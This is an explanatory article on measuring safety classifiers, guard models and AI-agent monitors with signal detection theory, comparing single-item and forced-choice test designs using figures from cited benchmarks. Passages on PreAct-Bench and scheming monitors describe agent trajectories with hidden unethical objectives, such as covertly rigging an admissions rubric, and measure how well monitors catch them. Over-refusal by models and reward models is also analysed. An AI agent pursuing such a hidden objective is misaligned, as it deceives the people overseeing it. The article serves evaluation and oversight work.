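# Forced-Choice and Single-Item Tests of Safety Classifiers

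## Sensitivity and response bias: the background

A safety classifier is a system that sorts text or behaviour into harmful and harmless. Companies use these classifiers to screen what users ask language models and what the models reply, and to monitor what AI agents do. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of items it sorts correctly, but two equally accurate classifiers can err in opposite directions. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave a range of models about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked each model which items to flag. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini got 85.6% right and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B got 86.4%, but gpt-5.4-mini missed 19% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%.

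Accuracy alone cannot show whether gpt-5.4-mini or Qwen2.5-32B is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, because it also depends on how readily each classifier flags. A classifier that flags on slight evidence will catch more harmful items but also wrongly flag more harmless ones, however well it can tell them apart. Signal detection theory uses the two error rates to measure sensitivity (how well a classifier tells harmful from harmless) separately from response bias (how readily it flags). On these measures, the two classifiers are about equally sensitive, and nearly all of the difference between them is bias.

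### What the classifiers put out

Guard models are safety classifiers that screen a language model's prompts or responses. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are well-known families. Most guards are language models themselves, tuned to reply with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Some also write prose, such as the guard trained in *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which gives a short rationale before its verdict.

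A language model that returns a one-word label also assigns a probability to each word it could write next. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a comparison of guard models, Hu took the probabilities of the two verdict words and rescaled them to add up to one, which gave a graded score for every guard. "Unsafe" then means that the score passed some threshold, which is 0.5 for the paper's headline scores. Qwen3Guard can also return a label for disputed cases, so whoever reads its output sets part of the threshold by choosing whether to count those cases as safe or unsafe. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried both readings on replies to disguised Chinese-language requests. With disputed cases counted as safe, Qwen3Guard caught 45% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 7% of the safe ones. Counting them as unsafe raised those rates to 60% and 15%.

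Monitors do a similar job for AI agents. A monitor reads an agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) and rates how suspicious they are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can foresee an unethical act from the innocent-looking steps before it. It compares prompted language models with a probe, which is a simple statistical classifier trained on another model's activations. Each monitor in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) is a prompted language model that reads an agent's tool calls and their results, reasons in writing, and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. This scale did much better than a yes or no answer when false alarms had to stay rare. Other monitors use a scale from 0 to 100.

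Someone still has to choose the threshold score at which a monitor raises an alarm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of a pool of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.

### Four outcomes

With a threshold in place, each item has one of four outcomes. A harmful item that the classifier flags is a hit, and one that it lets through is a miss. A harmless item that it flags is a false alarm, and one that it lets through is a correct rejection.

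The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that it flags. The miss rate is therefore 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Machine-learning papers usually call H recall or the true-positive rate, and F the false-positive rate. Medical writers call H "sensitivity", but that word has a different meaning in signal detection theory.

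The hit rate (H) can be badly misleading without the false-alarm rate (F). In Hu's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B caught 92% of the harmful items, slightly more than Qwen2.5-32B, but it also flagged 85% of the harmless ones. A benchmark made only of harmful items would have ranked Llama above Qwen.

### Two curves and a threshold

If a classifier gives every item a score, the scores of the harmless items can be drawn as one bell curve and those of the harmful items as another, further to the right. A useful classifier separates the two curves, but they nearly always overlap, because some harmless items look harmful and some harmful ones look harmless. Hu gives an example of each. Two of the models flagged a harmless sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents, while OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, which contains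 no slur.

The threshold is a vertical line across this picture. The share of the harmful curve to the right of the line is the hit rate (H), and the share of the harmless curve to the right of it is the false-alarm rate (F). Moving the line left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. The curves stay where they are, so the classifier's ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones doesn't change. To raise H and lower F together, the curves have to be further apart.

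Some guards combine an extreme threshold with little ability to separate safe cases from unsafe ones. On agent transcripts where any danger came from the agent's own conduct rather than from an attacker, *HINTBench* (2026) found that two guards from the AgentDoG family caught 91 to 96% of the unsafe cases but cleared only 7 to 14% of the safe ones. Their hit rate looks excellent, but they would get a similar one by flagging everything.

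### Computing d′ and c

Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; about two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average.) The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. Nobody needs to see the curves to work these out, because H and F are enough:

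d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The value z(p) is the point that has a proportion p of the area under the curve below it. Half the area lies below the average, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets provide z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution.

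If a classifier has H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, then 84% of the harmful items and 16% of the harmless items score above its threshold. This puts the threshold one standard deviation below the harmful average and one above the harmless average, so the averages are two standard deviations apart and the threshold is halfway between them. The formulas give the same result, with d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −(1 − 1)/2 = 0. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises H to about 0.93 and F to about 0.31, which leaves d′ at 2 and changes c to −0.5.

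A classifier with a negative c tends to flag items, and one with a positive c tends not to. A d′ of zero means that the classifier flags harmful and harmless items equally often, and a negative d′ means that it flags harmless items more often. PolyGuard, one of the guards that Yang and colleagues tested, flagged 43% of the unsafe replies and 69% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.7.

The formulas assume that both curves have the same spread. When the spreads differ, a related measure, d_a, replaces d′. Sources also measure c from different points. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, measures it from the midpoint, as above. Landy's textbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, measures it from the average of the harmless curve (called the "noise" in the field). In Landy's worked example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false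 alarms in 60, which gives c = 0.385. Measured from the midpoint, c for the same observer is −0.20. A reader who mistook 0.385 for a midpoint value would conclude that this observer is reluctant to flag, when the observer flags readily.

The table applies the formulas to error rates from Hu and from Yang and colleagues.

| Classifier | Rates from | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
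| gpt-5.4-mini | Hu | 0.806 | 0.097 | 86% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hu | 0.913 | 0.186 | 86% | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| WildGuard | Yang and colleagues | 0.231 | 0.031 | 82% | 1.1 | +1.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yang and colleagues | 0.431 | 0.081 | 82% | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Yang and colleagues | 0.635 | 0.124 | 83% | 1.5 | +0.4 |

The models gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-32B have equal accuracy and nearly equal sensitivity. The sensitivity values are approximate because Hu's rates are averages over seven quite different benchmarks. The three guards below them have accuracies within a percentage point of one another, but YuFeng-XGuard separates safe from unsafe noticeably better than WildGuard does. Models with equal accuracy can therefore differ in sensitivity, and both rates are needed to tell whether they do.

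Sensitivity and bias also respond to different causes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated a language model's refusals as flags, so refusing an unsafe request was a hit and refusing a safe one was a false alarm. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and computed d′ and c for 13 models. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models shifted in that direction, though the three proprietary ones answered only about 30 requests each. Sensitivity changed much less, and the changes were not consistent across models. Prompt type accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, and 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. Telling a model to be careful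 will therefore probably make it refuse more, but an increase in refusals doesn't show that it has become better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

### ROC curves, AUC and base rates

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots H against F as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. The curve is a straight diagonal line when d′ is zero and bows towards the top left as d′ grows. The point on the curve for the threshold in use is called the operating point.

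The AUC, or AUROC, is the area under that curve. It runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation, and it equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, it does not show whether the one in use is sensible, which can matter a good deal. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on one benchmark of agent transcripts but caught only 10.8% of the unsafe ones.

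The base rate is the share of harmful items in the traffic that a classifier receives. H comes from harmful items alone and F from harmless items alone, so altering only their mix can change accuracy but not d′ or c. About 20% of the replies in the test by Yang and colleagues were unsafe, so a guard that flagged nothing would have scored 80%, close behind the three guards in the table. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that rates damaged buildings, points out that when dangerous cases make up most of a benchmark, a criterion that flags more readily can raise accuracy while discrimination stays flat or gets worse. If 80% of the items are harmful, for example, shifting c from 0 to −0.5 raises the accuracy of the classifier with a d′ of 2 from 84% to about 88%, while its d′ stays the same.

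Bias is not in itself a defect, because the best threshold depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is. Landy derives this threshold, which in terms of c is ln(β)/d′, where β is the number of harmless items per harmful one, multiplied by the seriousness of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. With a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1% and equally serious errors, β is 99 and the best c is about 2.3. That setting minimizes the total number of errors, but the classifier catches only about one harmful item in ten. If a miss is 99 times as serious as a false alarm, the best c at the same base rate is zero. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, who has reason to set a high threshold because bombs are rare and a low one because missing a bomb is so serious.

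### From radar to medicine

Signal detection theory grew out of the radar operator's problem of telling an aircraft from random noise on the screen. In the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how people perceive faint sights and sounds. David Green and John Swets then developed it into a general theory of detection in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Older methods in the field had confused how well people could hear a tone with how willing they were to say they had heard it. Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection Theory: A User's Guide* (2005) is a standard handbook for the calculations. Health scientists began using ROC curves in the early 1970s, according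 to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, and Swets (1988), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, compared systems for medical imaging, weather forecasting and materials testing on a single scale. Medical researchers still use the theory in this way. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compares six examiners judging tumours of a salivary gland, and finds that two of them discriminated less well and also called tumours malignant more readily.

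### One item or two

The error rates above all come from single-item scoring, in which the classifier receives one item and gives it a label or a score. In a forced-choice test (two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC), it receives one harmful and one harmless item and must pick the harmful one. Because exactly one item in each pair is harmful, a general tendency to flag items can't affect the choice, and d′ can be calculated directly from the share of correct choices. Psychologists often describe the method as free of bias for this reason, although Landy notes that this is not quite true, since people asked which of two intervals contained the signal often favour one of them.

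## Choosing a design for the question at hand

Someone who has collected harmful and harmless items can test a classifier on them in four ways:

- Yes/no labels: the classifier sees one item and calls it safe or unsafe.
- Graded scores: the classifier sees one item and gives it a number.
- Pairs built from scores: the classifier scores every item alone, and the tester then pairs the items up and counts how often the harmful one scored higher.
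- Side-by-side pairs: the classifier sees a harmful and a harmless item together and picks the harmful one.

A test is forced-choice only if the classifier sees both items in a pair side by side. If it scores each item alone and the tester pairs the scores afterward, the classifier never compares the items. The two designs are easy to confuse because both produce a percentage of correct pairs, with 50% expected from guessing.

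### One item at a time

Yes/no labels produce one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and therefore one d′ and one c. These measures describe the classifier at the threshold in use, which is what anyone about to install it needs to know. They are weak evidence of how it performs at other thresholds, because d′ is calculated from a single pair of rates and assumes that the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe items are equally spread.

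Graded scores fill this gap by letting the tester try every threshold afterwards and draw the whole ROC curve. They take no extra work to collect when a guard model's word probabilities are available. A language model asked to write a number usually gives a coarser scale. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had language models rate replies from 1 to 10 and found that they tended to give several replies to a prompt the same rating. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many models gave every reply the same score, so their scores could not be used to rank the replies.

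### Pairs built from scores

Suppose that a classifier scores three matched pairs on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Topic | Harmful item | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 9 | 6 |
| Drugs | 5 | 3 |
| Fraud | 2 | 1 |

Pairing each harmful item with each harmless one gives nine pairs, and the harmful item has the higher score in six of them. That share, 67%, is the AUC (a tie counts as half a win), so the pairs add no information to the scores.

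Counting only the matched pairs gives 100%, because the harmful item scores higher than the harmless one within every topic. This fairly measures whether the classifier can tell harmful from harmless text on the same topic, but it doesn't show that the classifier gives high scores to anything about weapons and low scores to anything about fraud. A filter usually has one threshold for all topics, and no threshold works well here, because one low enough to catch the harmful fraud item also flags the harmless items on weapons and drugs. A tester who reports the matched figure should therefore also report the AUC over all pairs.

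### Side-by-side pairs

A classifier given both items can compare them, and may detect clues that it would have missed in either item alone. This is a different task from scoring each item separately, and its result can't be calculated from single-item scores. The order of the items can also affect the answer, which is known as position bias.

Showing a model both items at once doesn't always help. The counterspeech study converted models' single-item scores into pairwise verdicts and compared these with the same models' side-by-side verdicts. Neither method agreed consistently better with the reference labels. In one comparison, on the coherence of replies, Qwen 2.5 72B did significantly better from its single-item scores (0.353) than side by side (0.245), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The models were judging the quality of replies to hate speech rather than picking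 out harmful text, so safety tests may give different results.

Some side-by-side tests also let the judge avoid choosing. The pairwise judges in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) could answer A, B or "tie". This introduces a new kind of response bias, because judges can differ in how readily they call a tie.

### Two answers about one item

In two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), the alternatives are two items. A prompt such as "Is this text (A) unsafe or (B) safe?" presents only one item, but people sometimes call it 2AFC because it forces a choice between two answers. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, call the one-item version an A–Not A or "yes–no" design and say that the 2AFC label is incorrect. They cite an earlier paper that Kopiez co-wrote as an example of the confusion.

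A model can answer "unsafe" to every item in a single-item test, but not in a forced-choice test, where it has to choose between items shown side by side. Labeling the answers in a single-item test with letters doesn't remove the response bias, and may add a preference for one of the letters.

The two designs can give very different results. A person looking for very faint lights may honestly answer "I saw nothing" every time, yet do far better than chance when asked whether the light was at the top or the bottom of the screen. Similarly, a classifier with a very high threshold may call every item safe and still pick the harmful item out of most pairs.

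### Matching the design to the question

Testing whether a filter will work in deployment requires single items and the threshold that the filter will use. A deployed filter receives prompts one at a time, with no guarantee that one of any two is harmful. *PreAct-Bench* puts the share of malicious queries in real use at roughly 8%. At that rate, two prompts drawn at random are both harmless about 85% of the time, and exactly one is harmful about 15% of the time. A forced-choice test guarantees that exactly one prompt in each pair is harmful, which is information a deployed filter never has. It also removes the need to decide how suspicious a prompt must be before it is flagged.

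Düvel and Kopiez make the same argument about music. They think an experiment should present one recording at a time, because someone who wonders whether a guitar recording used a real amplifier or a digital simulation can't normally compare it with the other version.

A ranking test suits systems that compare candidates. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model drafts several replies, and a reward model scores them for quality and selects the best. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 drafts, the quality of the choices correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' average scores on the benchmark. The tasks covered mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions, so the result is limited evidence about safety. If all the drafts are harmful, the system will still send a harmful reply, even if it ranks them perfectly.

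Forced-choice pairs can test whether a model has any information that separates harmful items from harmless ones. A model that reliably picks the harmful item must have such information, wherever its threshold lies. The information could be trivial, such as a difference in length, unless the tester has matched the items carefully. A model that succeeds on pairs may still fail on single items. Failure on pairs is harder to interpret, since a strong position bias can hide information the model has.

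Either single-item scores or side-by-side pairs can show which of two classifiers ranks items better, as long as both classifiers take the same test. Computing the AUC from single-item scores usually takes less work. Side-by-side pairs are useful when a model's scores are too coarse to separate the items. Düvel and Kopiez also note that a forced-choice study needs slightly fewer participants than a single-item study to detect an effect of the same size.

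### Matched items judged one at a time

In the paired A–Not A design, the items come in matched pairs but the judge classifies each one alone, so a tester gets the benefit of matching without showing the two items together. Düvel and Kopiez illustrate it with a study in which 177 people heard six musical excerpts, each recorded once with a real amplifier and once with a simulation. Both versions had the same music and the same guitarist, so listeners couldn't use differences in content to tell them apart. Because they judged one recording at a time, they could still lean towards one answer, and the researchers could measure how much.

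For a safety classifier, each pair has one of four outcomes. The counts here are invented, for 100 pairs:

| Harmful item | Harmless item | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Passed | 40 |
| Flagged | Flagged | 35 |
| Passed | Passed | 15 |
| Passed | Flagged | 10 |

The hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate 45%, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −0.3. In half of the pairs the classifier gave the same answer twice, and that answer was "unsafe" more often than "safe". A side-by-side test doesn't allow the same answer for both items, so it can't show this bias toward "unsafe".

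Düvel and Kopiez use McNemar's test to check whether a judge discriminates at all. It compares the number of pairs with both answers right to the number with both wrong. Here the test statistic is (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test excludes pairs with the same answer twice because they add equally to hits and false alarms. Düvel and Kopiez recommend an exact version of the test, based on the binomial distribution, over this approximation.

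*PreAct-Bench* uses the same layout for monitors of AI agents. GPT-5-mini wrote its 1,000 trajectories (sequences of an agent's steps), which come in ethical and unethical versions of the same task. In the unethical version, the agent has a hidden objective. For example, an agent running university admissions might adjust the scoring rubric to favour candidates chosen in advance. The researchers replaced telltale phrases such as "frame as" and cut off each unethical trajectory before its first openly unethical step. Monitors then labelled each trajectory on its own. Human annotators also saw one trajectory at a time, because a side-by-side view "makes the contrast trivial".

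The benchmark reports F1, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. When half the items are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly that in all five subject areas. Three Qwen3Guard models scored far lower, averaging between 0.175 and 0.261, but F1 alone isn't enough to determine whether they failed to tell the trajectories apart or flagged too rarely. A guard that catches 10% of the unethical trajectories with no false alarms has an F1 of about 0.18, and so does one that flags 11% of all trajectories at random.

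Good monitors can also have similar F1 scores but make very different errors. Gemma3-27B and GPT-5.4 had average F1 scores of 0.839 and 0.815. Gemma caught 86% of the unethical trajectories, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 14% of the ethical ones. GPT-5.4 caught 69% and raised almost no false alarms. Hit and false-alarm rates would have shown this difference clearly, and the four-way count of pairs would have shown how often each monitor got both versions of a task right.

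### Pairs in reward-model tests

Researchers who build reward models have used pairs to test safety for several years. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) includes 740 safety pairs, each with a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. The reward model's choice was derived from separate scores for the two replies, and it was correct if the better reply scored higher. The better reply was a refusal in 490 pairs and an answer in the other 250, where the prompt only sounded dangerous.

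A model that always preferred refusals would have got 66% of these pairs right. Some of the models tested clearly favored one type of reply. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat leaned towards refusals and was right on 93% of the pairs with dangerous requests but only 42% of those where the prompt merely sounded dangerous. UltraRM-13b leaned the other way, with 18% and 95%. Pairing removed the threshold from the test but not these preferences, which were visible only because the benchmark had both types of pair.

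The safety part of RewardBench 2 doesn't test for excessive refusing. It has 450 prompts, each with one correct reply among four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues describe the correct reply as the only one of the four that doesn't comply with the request. By that description, a model that always preferred refusals would score 100%.

The same pairs can serve either design. *RightDiff* (2026) uses RewardBench and counts how often the better reply receives the higher reward. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows judges both replies together, in shuffled order, and asks which is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) allows both methods for its pairs of agent trajectories, and its criteria include the quality of refusals. Malik and colleagues tried language-model judges both ways and reported the better result for each model, so the judges' scores in the same column can come from different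 tasks.

An older project, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), reported single-item and paired results for the same cost models, which score how harmful a reply is and treat any score above zero as unsafe. Over three rounds of training, the models labelled 85 to 96% of single replies correctly but ordered only 74 to 76% of pairs correctly. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported 96% and 74% for a cost model from a related project.

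The lower figures again come from pairs built from scores. Both replies in a pair could be safe or both unsafe, and annotators then had to decide which was worse. People found that hard too. In the larger of the two datasets that Ji and colleagues released, annotators agreed with one another 82% of the time on whether a reply was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two replies was less harmful. The lower figures therefore don't mean that side-by-side comparison is harder, and the ranking accuracy can't replace a test on pairs with one harmful and one harmless reply.

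*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a competing cost model, later retested the original on 1,000 single replies. The original flagged all 534 unsafe replies, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, far below the original figures, though the two teams may have tested the model under different conditions. If the unsafe replies still scored higher than the safe ones, a paired test would have produced a good result and missed the false alarms. But a low threshold may not be the only problem. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming, the same cost model got at most 86 of 250 harmless cases and 51 of 200 harmful ones right. If its threshold had merely been too low, it would have caught nearly all of the harmful ones.

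### Costs and blind spots

With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, single-item scoring takes 200 calls to the classifier, and the scores can then be compared across all 10,000 harmful-harmless pairs without further calls. Showing all 10,000 pairs side by side would take 10,000 calls, or 20,000 to show each pair in both orders, so most testers will show only matched pairs.

| Design | Question answered | Blind spot | Cost with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items |
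|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels | How often does this filter miss harm or raise false alarms? | Performance at other thresholds | 200 calls |
| Graded scores | How well do the scores separate harmful from harmless, and where should the threshold go? | Differences finer than the scale; an AUC alone also leaves out the threshold in use | 200 calls |
| Pairs built from scores | Which classifier ranks items better? | The threshold; with matched pairs only, also differences in scores between topics | No calls beyond those for the scores |
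| Side-by-side pairs | Can the model pick out the harmful item when it sees both? | The threshold, and performance on single items | 200 longer calls for 100 matched pairs in both orders |

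## Scoring items one at a time: computing d-prime and the criterion

A single-item test needs a set of harmful and harmless items, a label for each, and a record of which ones the classifier flagged. Calculating d′ and c from these takes seconds in a spreadsheet. Most mistakes happen earlier, when the tester chooses the items and writes the question.

### Items and labels

All the classifiers in a comparison should receive the same items, because d′ depends on the difficulty of the items as well as the quality of the classifier. Hu drew 198 to 200 items from each of the seven benchmarks in Safety-Flag and published the item list, so anyone can give a new model the same test. Safety-Flag's even split between harmful and harmless items means that both error rates are calculated from a similar number of items, though the formulas don't require an even split.

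BeaverTails labels a prompt together with its reply, XSTest labels a prompt, and Ethics labels a described action as moral or immoral. Hu kept each benchmark's labels and converted them to "flag" or "do not flag" by a fixed rule. A tester also has to check that the labels fit the policy the classifier applies. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items in Hu's test, including most of those from BeaverTails. Hu left Ethics out of the results for guard models because they aren't designed to judge whether an action is moral.

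Wrong labels lower d′. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of the harmful items and 5% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 3.3. If one label in 20 is wrong, the measured rates become 90.5% and 9.5%, and d′ falls to 2.6. To check the labels in Safety-Flag, Hu had gpt-5.5 and claude-opus-4-8 relabel 150 items without seeing the originals. Both models agreed closely with the benchmark labels (0.89 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the Aegis items, however, they agreed with each other (0.91) much more than with the benchmark (0.68 and 0.61). Some of the Aegis labels may be wrong, or the two models may apply a different standard of harm than the benchmark does. The Aegis figures are rough because they come from only 25 items.

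The harmless items should include some that look harmful. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 28% of the harmless prompts from XSTest, which are designed to provoke needless refusals, but only 6% of the harmless items from ToxiChat. A test using only ToxiChat's harmless items would have made the model's false alarms look rare.

Leaving out borderline items has a similar effect. ToxiGen includes human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5, and Hu dropped every statement rated 3. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, so the classifier's d′ will probably be higher on such a set than on real traffic.

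### Answer letters

In many tests, a language model answers with a letter. In Hu's prompt, A meant "flag" and B meant "do not flag". A model that tends to answer A regardless of the item will appear to flag readily.

To check for this, Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve combinations, the swap made a model that had mostly raised false alarms mostly miss harm, or the reverse. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters caused such a reversal only once.

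OLMo-2-7B changed most, on the items from Ethics. The d′ and c values here follow from Hu's rates:

| Letter for "flag" | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.0 | +1.4 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Average of the two rates | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

OLMo-2-7B mostly answered B in both versions. The two values of c almost cancel, so its apparent bias against flagging immoral actions came from favoring the letter B.

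The remedy is to give the model every item under both letterings, called counterbalancing. The tester should calculate d′ and c for each lettering and then average the results. Averaging the hit and false-alarm rates first mixes the results of two very different thresholds, and in the table it gives a d′ of 0.5, far below the value for either lettering. Guard models that reply "safe" or "unsafe" don't need this step because they have no letters to swap.

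### From counts to d′ and c

The tester next counts the hits and the false alarms, using a rule fixed in advance for answers that are neither "flag" nor "do not flag". Hu found only 2 unreadable outputs among 8,388, but a model that often refuses to classify harmful text could produce many.

If the classifier flags all of the harmful items or none of the harmless ones, the formulas fail, because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual solution is the log-linear correction, which adds half a count to each of the four outcomes:

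H = (hits + 0.5) / (harmful items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (harmless items + 1)

Qwen2.5-32B, for example, flagged all 100 harmful prompts from XSTest and 28 of the 100 harmless ones. The calculation is:

1. H = 100.5/101 = 0.995 and F = 28.5/101 = 0.282.
2. z(H) = 2.58 and z(F) = −0.58.
3. d′ = 2.58 − (−0.58) = 3.16.
4. c = −(2.58 − 0.58)/2 = −1.00.

The model separates these prompts well, but its threshold is one standard deviation below the midpoint.

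In Excel, the formula for d′ is NORMSINV(H) − NORMSINV(F), and the formula for c is −(NORMSINV(H) + NORMSINV(F))/2. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the equivalent commands for other packages. In their example, which is useful for checking a spreadsheet, an H of 0.9332 and an F of 0.3085 give a d′ of 2.00 and a c of −0.50. They also warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, in which case a negative value means a reluctance to flag.

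### What the correction does to small samples

The log-linear correction puts a ceiling on d′. If a classifier judges 15 harmful and 15 harmless items without a single error, H is 15.5/16, or 0.969, and F is 0.5/16, or 0.031. That gives a d′ of about 3.7, which is the highest possible score on this test however good the classifier is. The ceiling rises slowly with the number of items:

| Items of each kind | Corrected H for a perfect score | Highest possible d′ |
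|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.969 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 6.2 |

Small tests are also very sensitive to single errors. With 15 harmful and 15 harmless items, one miss lowers d′ from 3.7 to 3.2 and moves c from 0 to about 0.3. Unequal numbers of harmful and harmless items can also move c away from 0. Even a perfect score on 8 harmful and 20 harmless items gives a c of about 0.2.

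Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, tested the log-linear correction in simulated experiments with a known d′. He compared it with a rule that replaces only rates of exactly 0 or 1, using 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every result, including those with no extreme rates. The log-linear correction always gave an average d′ below the true one. The replacement rule was usually further off and could err in either direction. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the replacement rule as the more common of the two, so a paper should state which correction it used.

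Neither correction works well when the threshold is extreme. In one of Hautus's simulations, the true d′ was 1 and the observer said "yes" to 95% of trials without a signal. The 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. A classifier that flags nearly everything will therefore tend to look less sensitive than it is, especially on a small test.

Llama-3.1-8B, an extreme case, flagged every item from Ethics, harmful or not. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers would record a d′ of zero for this. When Hu swapped the letters, the model flagged 83% of the harmful items and 42% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of about 1.2. The model could therefore partly separate the items even though its d′ on the first version of the test would be recorded as zero.

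### Safety-Flag re-analysed

Hu's main table (July 2026) gives false-alarm and miss rates for nine general-purpose models, but not d′ or c. The values below come from applying the formulas to those rates, which are averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.751 | 0.057 | 85% | 2.26 | +0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.913 | 0.186 | 86% | 2.25 | −0.23 |
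| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.806 | 0.097 | 86% | 2.16 | +0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.925 | 0.272 | 83% | 2.05 | −0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.792 | 0.165 | 82% | 1.79 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.739 | 0.151 | 80% | 1.67 | +0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.898 | 0.403 | 75% | 1.52 | −0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.459 | 0.098 | 68% | 1.19 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.923 | 0.848 | 54% | 0.40 | −1.23 |

Hu presents Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B as opposite failures, since Llama-3.1-8B flags almost everything and OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful items. The values of c confirm this, but OLMo-2-7B also has a considerably higher d′, which means it is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Moving each threshold to the midpoint would raise OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 68% to about 72%, and Llama-3.1-8B's only from 54% to about 58%. On these figures, most of Llama-3.1-8B's problem is poor sensitivity, which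 changing the threshold cannot fix.

gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B have nearly the same d′ but differ in c. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, gpt-4.1-mini would miss 249 harmful items and wrongly flag 57 harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B would miss 87 and wrongly flag 186.

Hu's conclusion that the choice of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses holds only if the threshold stays at the even odds between A and B that Hu used. Hu recorded the probabilities of the two letters for both models, so someone using Qwen2.5-32B could require a higher probability before flagging and get error rates close to gpt-4.1-mini's.

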